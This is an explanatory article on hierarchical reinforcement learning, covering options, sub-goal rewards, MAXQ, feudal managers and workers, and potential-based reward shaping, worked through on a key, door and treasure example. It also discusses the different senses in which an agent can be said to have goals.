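# Learned sub-goals and options in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and whether an agent chooses its own goals under a fixed reward

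## Rewards, policies and what "goal" can mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, using a numerical score as feedback. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds units of behaviour longer than a single action, such as "go to the door", which can replace a few hundred motor commands. Engineers sometimes write these units by hand. In other systems the agent learns them, and part of the agent trains to reach an intermediate condition with its own test of success, while the designers score the whole system only on the final result. Researchers usually call the intermediate condition a sub-goal. Whether it is a goal in any fuller sense, and whether it makes sense to say the agent chose it, depends on how the system works and on which of several meanings of "goal" is used.

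### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, an agent is in a state, a description of the situation that includes everything from the past that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action using a rule called its policy, and the environment responds with a new state and a number, the task reward. The designer fixes the rule that produces this number. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as part of the environment because the agent cannot change it at will.

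Training tries to make the return large, and the return is a sum over the future in which later rewards count for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the hierarchical branch of the field, define the return from time t as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ is the discount, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state under a given policy. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as that of any other policy.

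A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. An agent stands in a building with a treasure behind a locked door. The key is 4 steps away, the door is 3 steps beyond the key, and the treasure is 3 steps beyond the door. Taking the treasure pays 1 and ends the episode. Everything else pays 0, picking up the key included, and the discount is 0.9. An agent that wastes no steps collects nine zeros and then a 1, so the start is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.387. The same sum gives the value of every point on the way:

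| Where the agent is | Steps left | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 0.387 |
| Key in hand | 6 | 0.590 |
| Through the door | 3 | 0.810 |
| One step from the treasure | 1 | 1.000 |

The value rises by about 0.2 on the way to the key, although the agent has received no reward. This works only if the state includes whether the agent has the key. An agent at the door with the key is 3 steps from the treasure, so the door square has a value of 0.81. Without the key, the agent must go back for it and needs 9 steps to reach the treasure, so the same square has a value of 0.43.

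The agent does not start out with these numbers. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α = 1, all estimates start at zero, and the agent happens to walk the right route every time. The first success changes only the estimate for the last step, which becomes 1. The second success raises the estimate for the step before it to 0.9, and the estimate at the start reaches 0.387 on the tenth. Real agents first have to find the treasure by wandering, which takes far longer. The slow backward spread of these estimates is much of the reason longer units of behaviour are appealing.

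### Four things that go by the name of "goal"

The designer has a task in mind before there is any reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice thinks of something she would like Bob to do, then constructs a reward function to get him to do it. The paper proposes treating reward as a way to convey a task, while leaving open what a task is. The task and the reward can differ even in the building with the treasure. Suppose Alice built it to find out whether agents can learn to use keys. Her reward function doesn't involve the key, so an agent that got in through an open window would collect the full reward while failing at her task.

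In the technical literature, "goal" very often means the reward function. Sutton and Barto ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer, "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". They add that a goal should specify what the designer wants, not how to get it. Rewarding an intermediate step can keep the agent from doing what the designer wants. Suppose the designer tries to help by giving the agent a reward of 0.2 each time it picks up the key, and the agent can drop the key and pick it up again every two steps. Once it holds the key, repeating this forever gives a return of about 0.95, compared with 0.59 for going on to the treasure, so an agent that maximised its return would never open the door.

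A goal can also be a target represented inside the agent. Psychologists usually mean something like this, and Abel and Ho (2026) start from this sense in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They describe two features of goals, but don't call them a definition. Goals control behaviour rationally, and they combine with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury, and then learns that stretching prevents it, starts to stretch. The classic animal experiment works on the same principle. Experimenters train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat, after only a little training, stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it had a goal and not just a habit.

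A trained agent need not contain its reward function as a target of this kind. The Q-learning agent above ends up with a table of numbers, one for each pair of state and action, and it would keep walking to the treasure if someone deleted the reward function after training. No entry in the table marks the treasure or the key as the thing to reach. Some hierarchical agents, by contrast, have parts that train on an internal reward for reaching a particular condition. Klissarov and colleagues distinguish this reward from the environment's because it is part of the agent rather than the environment. Finding out whether an agent has an internal target therefore requires examining that agent, not just its reward function.

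The last sense of "goal" is an aim that an observer attributes. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton (2020) treats "achieving goals" as a stance that an observer takes towards a system. His example is a thermostat, which its user can see as trying to hold the temperature. He had already proposed this in a 2016 post. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on *The Definition of Intelligence*, the post borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one helps us understand its behaviour. An observer can apply this sense without examining the system's internals, but it is easy to satisfy. If a thermostat qualifies, so does an agent that reliably heads for a key, and for the first four steps "it is after the key" and "it is after the treasure" predict the same movements.

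Some apparent disagreements about sub-goals disappear once people specify which sense of "goal" they mean. One person can correctly call the key a goal because that predicts the agent's path, while another can correctly deny it because the reward function assigns no reward to keys.

Philosophers distinguish between instrumental ends, which are pursued because they help to bring about something else, and final ends, which are pursued for their own sake. The key looks like a clear case of an instrumental end. To test this, we could leave the door unlocked, let the agent find this out, and offer it a shorter route that misses the key. If the agent pursued the key only for the sake of the treasure, it should now ignore the key. If it still goes for the key, that is weaker evidence that the key is a final end, because the agent might just be repeating a trained route without pursuing the key in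 any sense. Instrumental ends are still goals. For example, a person who saves for years to buy a house has saving as a goal, even though the money is only a means.

### The reward hypothesis and its limits

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This comes close to claiming that every goal reduces to a reward function, which would make several of these senses of "goal" much less important. The hypothesis has been a useful organising idea for the field, but it is true only under certain conditions, and researchers have now worked out much of what they are.

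Abel and colleagues studied tasks that consist of a set of acceptable policies, and asked whether some reward function makes all of those policies optimal and every other policy worse. They allowed only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on earlier steps. For some environments and some sets of policies, no such reward exists. In their simplest case, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions is acceptable.

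*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the reason in general form. A reward function determines a set of best actions for each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from those sets. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both best actions in every square. A policy that goes left in one square and up in the next is then also optimal, which the task forbids. By the same argument, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

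It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The grid problem goes away if the state records the direction of the last move, since the designer can then penalize turning. But the failures do not seem confined to contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets that reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although they caution that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

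Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining a goal by policies in the first place. If the goal already lists the right behaviour, the agent has little left to work out. They start from preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over histories, and they prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four of them are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern:

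- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

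The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is new. It requires that putting one extra step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their utility by γ for that step. In the building, a future that reaches the treasure in three steps has a utility 0.81 higher than an empty one. Putting one more step in front of both reduces the difference to 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729. Preferences that obey only the first four axioms still correspond to a kind of reward, the change in utility at each step, but that reward generally depends on the entire history.

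*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the completeness axiom rules out a person who thinks happiness and justice cannot be compared. The independence axiom rules out some ordinary attitudes to risk, such as preferring a certain million to a gamble with a higher average payoff, but preferring the gamble when both options offer only a small chance of winning.

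None of this is a problem for the treasure, because "get the treasure, and sooner is better" is about as easy to write as a reward as any task could be. Bowling and colleagues also draw a distinction that is more relevant to the key. Subjective goals express the agent's own preferences, while objective goals express those of a designer who wants the agent to pursue something. Their result covers both cases, so a reward function can fit a set of preferences perfectly without showing whose preferences they are.

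A trained agent crossing the building walks four steps to the key, picks it up and turns towards the door. The designer chose the reward, and the key is not part of it. Is fetching the key one of the agent's goals, or only part of how it gets the treasure? If it is a goal, did the agent choose it?

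## Options: actions that last many steps

Whether fetching the key is one of the agent's goals depends partly on what "fetching the key" is inside the agent. A flat agent picks every primitive action directly, a primitive action being one that lasts a single time step. For such an agent, "fetching the key" is just an observer's name for four moves in a row. A hierarchical agent can have a separate component for it, and the usual form of that component is an option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the definition that most of the field still uses. An option is a behaviour that lasts one or more steps, and it has three parts:

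- The initiation set, I, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The policy, π, gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs.
- The termination function, β, gives the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in a given state.

For "fetch key", the initiation set contains every state in which the agent doesn't have the key. The policy moves the agent one step closer to the key. The termination function is 1 in states where the agent has the key and 0 everywhere else.

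### One option from start to finish

The agent starts without the key, so "fetch key" is available. The high-level policy, the rule for choosing which option to run next, selects it. The option's policy then chooses the first move. After each of the first three moves, the agent still has no key, so β is 0 and the option continues. The fourth move brings the agent to the key, so β is 1 and the option ends. The high-level policy now chooses again, having made one decision over four moves where a flat agent would have made four.

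An option is more flexible than a fixed list of moves. If someone pushes the agent one square to the left halfway through, the option's policy has an action for the new square, so the agent still gets to the key. A fixed list of four moves would leave it one square off.

A primitive action is also an option, one that always ends after one step. Sutton and colleagues defined options this way so that an agent can choose from a single set containing both primitive actions and longer behaviours.

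"Fetch key" is a Markov option because it depends only on the current state. Some useful options need memory, such as one that times out after twenty steps, because the state usually doesn't include a step count. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination function can depend on everything that has happened since the option started. Klissarov and colleagues mention an alternative that requires no counting, in which the option ends with probability 1/20 at every step. It then lasts twenty steps on average, but about 36% of runs last longer.

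### Planning with options

The setting described so far is called a Markov decision process because the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In a semi-Markov decision process, an action can also take a variable amount of time. Sutton and colleagues show that a Markov decision process becomes a semi-Markov one when the agent chooses only among a fixed set of options and runs each to its end. This is because, once the agent starts an option in some state, the probabilities of where the option will end, how long it will take and how much reward the agent will collect on the way depend only on that option and that state. Researchers already had planning and learning methods for semi-Markov decision processes, with proofs that they converge, and could now use them for options.

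This description holds at the moments when the agent chooses an option. Between these choices, the current state may not be enough to predict the agent's next action. An option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down can prescribe different actions in the same state, so an observer would also need to know which option is running.

The result also assumes that the high-level policy has access to the full state. Designers often give it a coarser description, such as which room the agent is in. But the chance of leaving quickly by a particular door can depend on where the agent entered the room. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) handle this by letting the high-level model depend on the previous room as well as the current one. They also require that whenever the high-level model gives a move between rooms a high probability, some option can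 make that move with high probability and in few steps.

To plan with an option, an agent needs a model of what the option does. The model has a reward part and a transition part. If the option starts in state s and lasts k steps, the reward part is the expected discounted reward along the way:

r(s, o) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ]

The transition part combines where the option ends with how long it takes to get there:

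p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × Pr(o ends in s′ after k steps)

Suppose the agent in the building has three options, "fetch key", "open door" and "reach treasure", and each follows the shortest route. Their models, from the points where the agent would normally start them, are:

| Option | Steps | Reward part | Transition part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key | 4 | 0 | 0.9⁴ = 0.656, to "key in hand" |
| Open door | 3 | 0 | 0.9³ = 0.729, to "through the door" |
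| Reach treasure | 3 | 0.9² = 0.810 | 0.9³ = 0.729, to the end of the episode |

The agent is certain to end up with the key, so the 0.656 is below 1 only because of discounting over four steps, and it is not a probability. If the agent took four steps half the time and six steps the other half, the entry would be the average of 0.656 and 0.531, or 0.594.

With these models, the value of a state obeys a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one state through the values of the states that can follow it:

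V(s) = max over o of [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

The maximum is over the options available in s, and the sum is over the states where each option might end. A planner can find the values by setting them all to zero and then applying the equation in repeated sweeps. Each sweep recomputes the value of every state from the previous sweep's values.

| After sweep | Through the door | Key in hand | Start |
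|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.590 | 0.387 |

The second sweep multiplies 0.729 by 0.810 to get 0.590, and the third multiplies 0.656 by 0.590 to get 0.387. The flat agent would compute the same values, but it would need ten sweeps to get a value to the start, because planning with only primitive actions carries value back one step per sweep. The comparison leaves out the work of building the three models, which can be large.

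Learning speeds up in the same way. The version of Q-learning for options makes one correction each time an option ends:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here r is the discounted reward the agent collected while the option ran. If α = 1 and the agent picks the right option every time, the estimate at the start reaches 0.387 on the third success instead of the tenth.

Correcting value estimates only once each time an option runs wastes most of the experience gathered along the way. For Markov options, intra-option methods can make a correction after every step, for every option whose policy is consistent with the action the agent took. Sutton and colleagues tested such a method on an agent that chose only primitive actions, at random. The agent learned accurate values for a set of options without ever running one.

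### The four-rooms experiment

Sutton and colleagues tested planning with options on a grid of four rooms, each with two exits through hallways one square wide. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three, and it stays where it is if it would hit a wall. The researchers wrote eight options, one for each exit of each room. Each option takes the agent from anywhere in the room to that exit by a shortest path, while keeping the risk of entering the other hallway low. The researchers also gave the planner an exact model of each option.

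In the first test, the goal was one of the hallway squares. Reaching it was worth 1, the discount was 0.9, and all other values started at zero. With primitive actions, the region with correct values grew by one square per sweep, and after two sweeps most of the grid still had a value of zero. With the hallway options, one sweep gave accurate values to every square in the two rooms next to the goal. After a second sweep, the whole grid had accurate values and the planner had a complete and optimal policy. Each sweep also took less computation, because a typical square had only two options with two possible outcomes each, compared with four primitive actions with four possible outcomes each.

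Sutton and colleagues point out that this was a very favourable case, because some of the options end exactly at the goal. In the second test, they put the goal in the middle of a room. The hallway options lead only to hallways and could not reach this goal alone, so the planner used them together with the primitive actions. Values spread one square at a time for two sweeps, until they reached a hallway, and from the third sweep they spread mostly room by room. By the fourth sweep, the values were close to correct everywhere. Without the options, only squares within three steps of the goal would have had any value by then.

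The researchers then had agents learn the same two tasks by trial and error. In both tasks, agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent that had only hallway options ended up performing worse than the others. It could reach the goal only when a random slip on the way between two hallways put it on the right square.

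### What options cannot do, and how they can hurt

Options don't raise the best return an agent can get if it can already use every primitive action. An option works by choosing primitive actions, so no policy that uses options can beat an optimal policy over primitive actions. In the building, the optimal value of the start state is 0.387 with or without the "fetch key" option.

An agent can do worse without its primitive actions. In the earlier case, the door is unlocked and a shorter route bypasses the key. If that route takes eight steps, it is worth 0.9⁷, or 0.478. An agent with only the three options can't take it, because "fetch key" is the only option available at the start, so it keeps getting 0.387. The agent fetches the key because it has no other choice, though someone watching might conclude that it wants the key for its own sake.

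*Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013; first appeared in 1998) gives a limit on how much value can be lost by planning with macro-actions alone. These macro-actions are options that run until the agent leaves a region, such as a room. To construct a good one, the planner needs estimates of the value of each exit. If the estimates are wrong by at most ε, and each region has a macro-action that is optimal for those estimates, the resulting values are within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the optimum. If every macro-action lasts at least τ steps, the limit shrinks to 2εγ^τ/(1 − γ^τ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.18, or about 0.03 if every macro-action lasts at least five steps.

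Keeping the primitive actions avoids this loss, but the extra options can slow planning down. Hauskrecht and colleagues report that if the starting values are too high everywhere, a planner with added macro-actions needs at least as many sweeps as one without them. This is because the Bellman equation takes a maximum over the available choices, and adding choices can never lower a maximum, so the macro-actions can only hold up values that need to fall. They can only help when values start too low and need to rise. Each sweep also takes longer. In a maze with 121 states, a sweep took 0.045 seconds with primitive actions and 0.12 seconds with macro-actions added. It took 0.019 seconds when the planner used only macro-actions and only the states on the borders between rooms.

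For an agent that learns by trial and error, the main danger of options is that they change where it explores. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used almost the same four rooms, with the goal near the lower right corner. They gave one agent four correct options from the start, each leading from anywhere in the building to one of the doorways. Over 50 runs, this agent did worse than ordinary Q-learning. Its value estimates all started at zero, so until it first found the goal, it chose at random among four primitive actions and up to four options. Every option took it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. The chance of picking five primitive actions in a row was only about 1 in 30, and those actions also had to lead toward the goal.

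The same options helped when Jong and colleagues restricted them. An agent that received them after 20 episodes quickly reached the optimal policy, because by then it had learned something about where the goal was. An agent that had them from the first episode, but couldn't start them in the goal's room, also learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. Sutton and colleagues probably got much better results because their hallway options led only to the exits of the agent's current room, while a single random choice in the 2008 experiment could send the agent across the building.

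Jong and colleagues also doubted some of the earlier evidence for options. In many studies, agents built options partway through learning, using experience replay, which means storing past steps and learning from them again. The researchers compared such an agent with one that replayed its experience the same number of times but built no options, and both improved by the same amount. In another test, they started all value estimates at an optimistic level, a common way to make an agent try everything. Options then made no difference to learning speed, even when one of them led straight to the goal from every square, because the agent still had to try all the alternatives often enough to learn that they were no better.

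Taking choices away did help a lot. One agent could use only options outside the goal's room and only primitive actions inside it. An option could leave it in one of 4 squares and a primitive action in one of 24, so it had much less to learn than an agent that could make any move in any of the 104 squares. But the designers had to know which room the goal was in. An agent that had to discover this restriction itself would first have to explore the rooms that the restriction would let it ignore. Jong and colleagues suggest that the solution is to generalise. For example, an agent that has explored several empty rooms could learn to walk straight through the next one.

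### When the cost is worth paying

Klissarov and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance, data and computation. Hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to learn from less data. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors saves an agent from learning the motor control, but the skill may fail on a door that sticks. Finding good options also takes a lot of data and computation, and can take more than solving the task with a flat agent. It makes the most sense when the agent can reuse the options in many tasks.

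Hauskrecht and colleagues measured how much time macro-actions save in planning. They moved the goal of their 121-state maze to 25 random places and solved each version with and without macro-actions. Preparing the macro-actions took 24.5 seconds. After that, solving a new version took an average of 4.9 seconds with them and 5.9 seconds without them, so the time saved made up for the preparation after 24 tasks. The solutions found with macro-actions were slightly worse, with an average cost of 10.7 compared with 10.0.

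The savings also depend on how good the options are and how long they last. According to Cipollone and colleagues, theoretical work by Fruit, Lazaric and others found that whether options help or harm learning depends on factors such as how close they are to optimal behaviour and how much they shorten the longest journeys between states. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how much data a hierarchical agent needs to learn to reach distant targets. If each option lasts only one step, the estimate is roughly the same as for a flat agent.

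### An option does not need a goal

As Klissarov and colleagues note, nothing in the definition requires an option to optimise an objective. "Walk north for five steps" is a valid option. The agent can start it anywhere, its policy always gives "north", and it ends after the fifth step. There is no place the agent is supposed to reach. If the agent starts the option right below a wall, it pushes against the wall five times and the option ends as usual.

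An option can end because it has succeeded or because it has failed, so its termination function β doesn't always identify its goal. It does for "fetch key", which ends exactly when the agent has the key. But Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot with an option for docking with its battery charger, which ends when the robot has docked or when the charger is out of sight. In both cases β is 1, and nothing else in the triple marks docking as a success and losing sight of the charger as a failure.

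The triple also doesn't specify what makes one policy for fetching the key better than another. Jong and colleagues describe an option as the solution to a subtask rather than the subtask itself. For the agent to get better at fetching the key, designers have to add a measure of success, such as a value for each state in which the option can end.

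## Sub-goals: options with their own measure of success

The usual way to give an option a measure of success is to give it its own reward, called a sub-goal reward. For "fetch key", a designer could set this reward to 1 on the step that picks up the key and 0 on every other step. The option's policy trains on it just as a flat agent trains on the task reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible sub-goal return from four steps away is 0.9³, or 0.729. Klissarov and colleagues call options that have an objective "subgoal options".

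A sub-goal reward lets the agent start learning the option the first time it picks up the key. Without one, an agent that has never found the treasure has no evidence that the key is useful, because the task reward is 0 on every step between the start and the key. If α = 1 and the agent takes the right route every time, the option's estimate at the start reaches 0.729 on the fourth pickup, even if the agent has never opened the door. A sub-goal reward can also distinguish success from failure for the docking robot, because the designer can set a reward of 1 for docking and 0 for losing sight of the charger.

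Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that covers all the common kinds of sub-goal. A sub-goal consists of two functions. The cumulant c is a number that the agent adds up at every step, and the stopping value z is a number that it adds once, for the state in which the option stops. An option that stops after k steps is worth

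E[c(S₁) + γc(S₂) + … + γᵏ⁻¹c(Sₖ) + γᵏ⁻¹z(Sₖ)]

The sub-goal fixes c and z, and the agent searches for the policy π and termination function β that maximize the sum. In the example above, c is 0 everywhere and z is 1 at the key. A designer who wants the shortest path to the key can instead set c to −1 on every step and z to 0 at the key, and forbid stopping anywhere else.

The agent's whole task also has this form. Its cumulant is the task reward, and the agent cannot stop before the episode ends. So if "goal" means a reward function, fetching the key is a goal of the option in the same way that getting the treasure is a goal of the whole agent, regardless of who chose c and z.

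### Subtasks written by a programmer

In Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2008; first published in 2000), a programmer divides the task into subtasks. Each subtask has a test for when it is over, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it can use, and a pseudo-reward (his term for a sub-goal reward) for each way it can end. The agent then learns a policy for every subtask.

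His main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. The taxi must pick up a passenger at one of four marked squares and drop them off at one of the four. The reward is −1 for every action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place. The programmer writes one subtask for getting the passenger and one for delivering them, and both use a smaller subtask, "navigate to square t".

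The agent learns each subtask from the task reward plus that subtask's pseudo-reward. In practice, Dietterich set the pseudo-reward to 0 for endings that achieve the sub-goal and to a large penalty, such as −100, for all other endings. Because every action gives a reward of −1, the best policy for a subtask reaches its sub-goal quickly.

The agent uses the pseudo-reward only for learning, and leaves it out when it estimates the value of a state in the whole task. Suppose the taxi is one step from the passenger, and delivery will take 8 actions after the pickup. MAXQ adds −1 for the move, −1 for the pickup and 12 for the delivery (a reward of 20, minus 1 for each of the 8 actions), so it values the state at 10.

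Dietterich found it easy to make mistakes when defining sub-goals. In one example, a robot starts in the left room of a two-room maze and has to reach a goal in the right room. The left room's subtask succeeds when the robot leaves the room. Suppose the programmer makes the right room's subtask succeed when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the left room. It then leaves that room again and repeats the loop forever, never reaching the goal even though every subtask succeeds.

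### One policy for many goals

"Navigate to square t" covers four destinations because the square is a parameter. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), extends this idea to a large set of goals. Here g describes the current goal, so the same policy can produce different actions in the same state when g changes. In Klissarov and colleagues' formalism, each goal has a reward for reaching it and a continuation function, which works like a discount and sets the timescale for pursuing the goal.

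In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues proposed learning the values for all goals with a single function, V(s, g; θ), where θ stands for the learned parameters. They factored the observed values into one vector for each state and one for each goal, then trained the function to produce these vectors from descriptions of the state and the goal. Such a function can estimate values for combinations of state and goal that the agent has never tried. For example, an agent that has practised walking to the key and to the door might already have a reasonable estimate for walking to a square between them.

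In a fixed "fetch key" option, the target is implicit in the trained policy. A goal-conditioned policy takes its target as an input, so changing that input redirects the agent without retraining. Such an input is closer to what psychologists mean by a goal, but the policy does not choose it, so another part of the system or a person has to supply it.

### Managers and workers

In one long-standing design, a higher level of the agent sets the goal for a lower one. Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, arranged an agent in levels, with "managers" that set tasks for the level below and reward it for completing them, and "workers" at the bottom that act on the environment. Under a rule they called reward hiding, a manager must reward the level below for carrying out its command, whether or not this helps the manager with its own task. For example, a worker sent to fetch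 a key gets its reward for doing so even if the door turns out to be unlocked, but gets no reward for obeying if it finds the treasure without fetching the key.

The lower levels don't need to understand their commands at first, so a command such as "fetch key" can begin as an arbitrary label. Each component learns whatever behaviour earns it the most reward. According to Dayan and Hinton, what a command then means to a component is how it influences that component's choices.

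Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar division in h-DQN, a system with two levels of deep reinforcement learning. The upper level picks a sub-goal, and the lower level picks primitive actions until it reaches the sub-goal or meets another stopping condition. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a third component, an internal critic, which checks whether the agent has reached the sub-goal and gives the lower level a reward, for example 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. The upper level trains on the task reward and the lower level on the critic's reward. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the system on a small artificial problem and on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. Later systems also learned the sub-goals from the task reward.

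A hierarchical agent has two measures of success, which are whether it reaches its sub-goals and how much reward it earns on the task. It can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a good lower-level policy will reach a sub-goal just as reliably when that sub-goal doesn't help the agent earn reward.

### When the sub-goal and the task disagree

The two measures can conflict even when the sub-goal is sensible. Suppose the agent is in a room with two exits. The near exit is 2 steps away, and the treasure is 9 steps beyond it. The far exit is 4 steps away, and the treasure is 3 steps beyond it. Reaching the treasure still gives a reward of 1, and the discount is still 0.9. The designer has given the agent two options, "leave the room" and "go to the treasure". "Leave the room" has a sub-goal reward of 1 for going out through either exit.

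| | Near exit | Far exit |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to leave the room | 2 | 4 |
| Sub-goal return | 0.9¹ = 0.900 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Steps to the treasure in total | 11 | 7 |
| Task return | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 |

The best policy for leaving the room takes the near exit, which reduces the task return from 0.531 to 0.349. More training won't help, because the option has already learned its sub-goal perfectly. The high-level policy can't correct the choice of exit either, because it can only choose to leave the room, and the option's own policy picks the exit.

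Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimality that require different policies in such cases. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it gets the highest return of any policy that fits the hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of any smaller subtasks it uses. Taking the near exit is recursively optimal here, but taking the far exit is hierarchically optimal, because the hierarchy allows "leave the room" to end at either exit.

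Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best policy overall, as it was when the agent with only three options couldn't take the shortcut past the key.

MAXQ converges to a recursively optimal policy. Dietterich accepted this weaker guarantee because the agent can learn a subtask once and reuse it if the best way to complete it doesn't depend on what comes afterwards. The agent can also ignore much of the state. For example, a taxi's best route to a square doesn't depend on whether it has a passenger, so the same navigation policy works for pickups and deliveries. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than flat Q-learning when its subtasks ignored irrelevant details like this. But a "leave the room" option that ignores the treasure's location can't learn to choose the far exit when the treasure makes that exit better.

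One solution is to replace "leave the room" with two options, one for each exit. The high-level policy can then learn to choose the far exit. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers missed the problem because their subtasks could each end in only one state. Separate options are manageable with two exits, but a subtask such as "put the box down somewhere" may have thousands of possible endings.

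Dietterich also shows that the conflict disappears if the pseudo-reward for ending a subtask in a state equals the value of that state. In his two-room maze, where every move has a reward of −1, the pseudo-rewards would be −2 for one door and −6 for the other. In the room with the treasure outside, they would be 0.81 for the far exit and 0.43 for the near one. But the agent can't know these values until it has solved the rest of the task. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, and uses the results to improve the guesses. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly is not always faster than solving the original task without a hierarchy.

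### Shaping: a bonus that cancels out

Designers can also reward progress towards a sub-goal without giving the agent a separate option for it, by adding a bonus to the task reward. This is called reward shaping. A poorly chosen bonus can change the best behaviour. With the bonus for key pickups, for example, the agent could earn more reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up than by getting the treasure. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a real case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle ended up riding in circles.

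Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, these bonuses cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second step, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do the terms for every later state. If the potential is 0 once the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends on where the agent started, but not on what it did, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount. For the best values of each action, the effect is

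Q*(s, a) with the bonus = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The bonus subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can lead to worse behaviour in some environments, so a designer can't safely use one without further assumptions about the environment.

With potentials, the agent no longer gains by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. Let Φ be 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key now adds 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, to the reward, and dropping it subtracts 0.2. Each step the agent takes while holding the key subtracts 0.02. For an agent that already holds the key, dropping it and picking it up forever is worth −0.2, and going to the treasure is worth 0.59 − 0.2, or 0.39. The difference is still 0.59, as it was before the designer added any bonus.

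Shaping also resolves the conflict between the two exits. If Φ is 0.5 outside the room and 0 inside it, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.45 on the step that takes it out, −0.05 on each step outside except the last, and −0.5 on the last. On either route, the discounted sum of these rewards is exactly 0, so the near exit is still worth 0.349 and the far exit 0.531.

This works only if the agent takes into account the later losses that offset the bonus. Suppose the designer used the same bonus to train a separate "leave the room" option, which counts reward only until it reaches an exit. The option would collect the bonus without the later losses. Its return would be 0.405 for the near exit and 0.328 for the far exit, so it would again take the near one.

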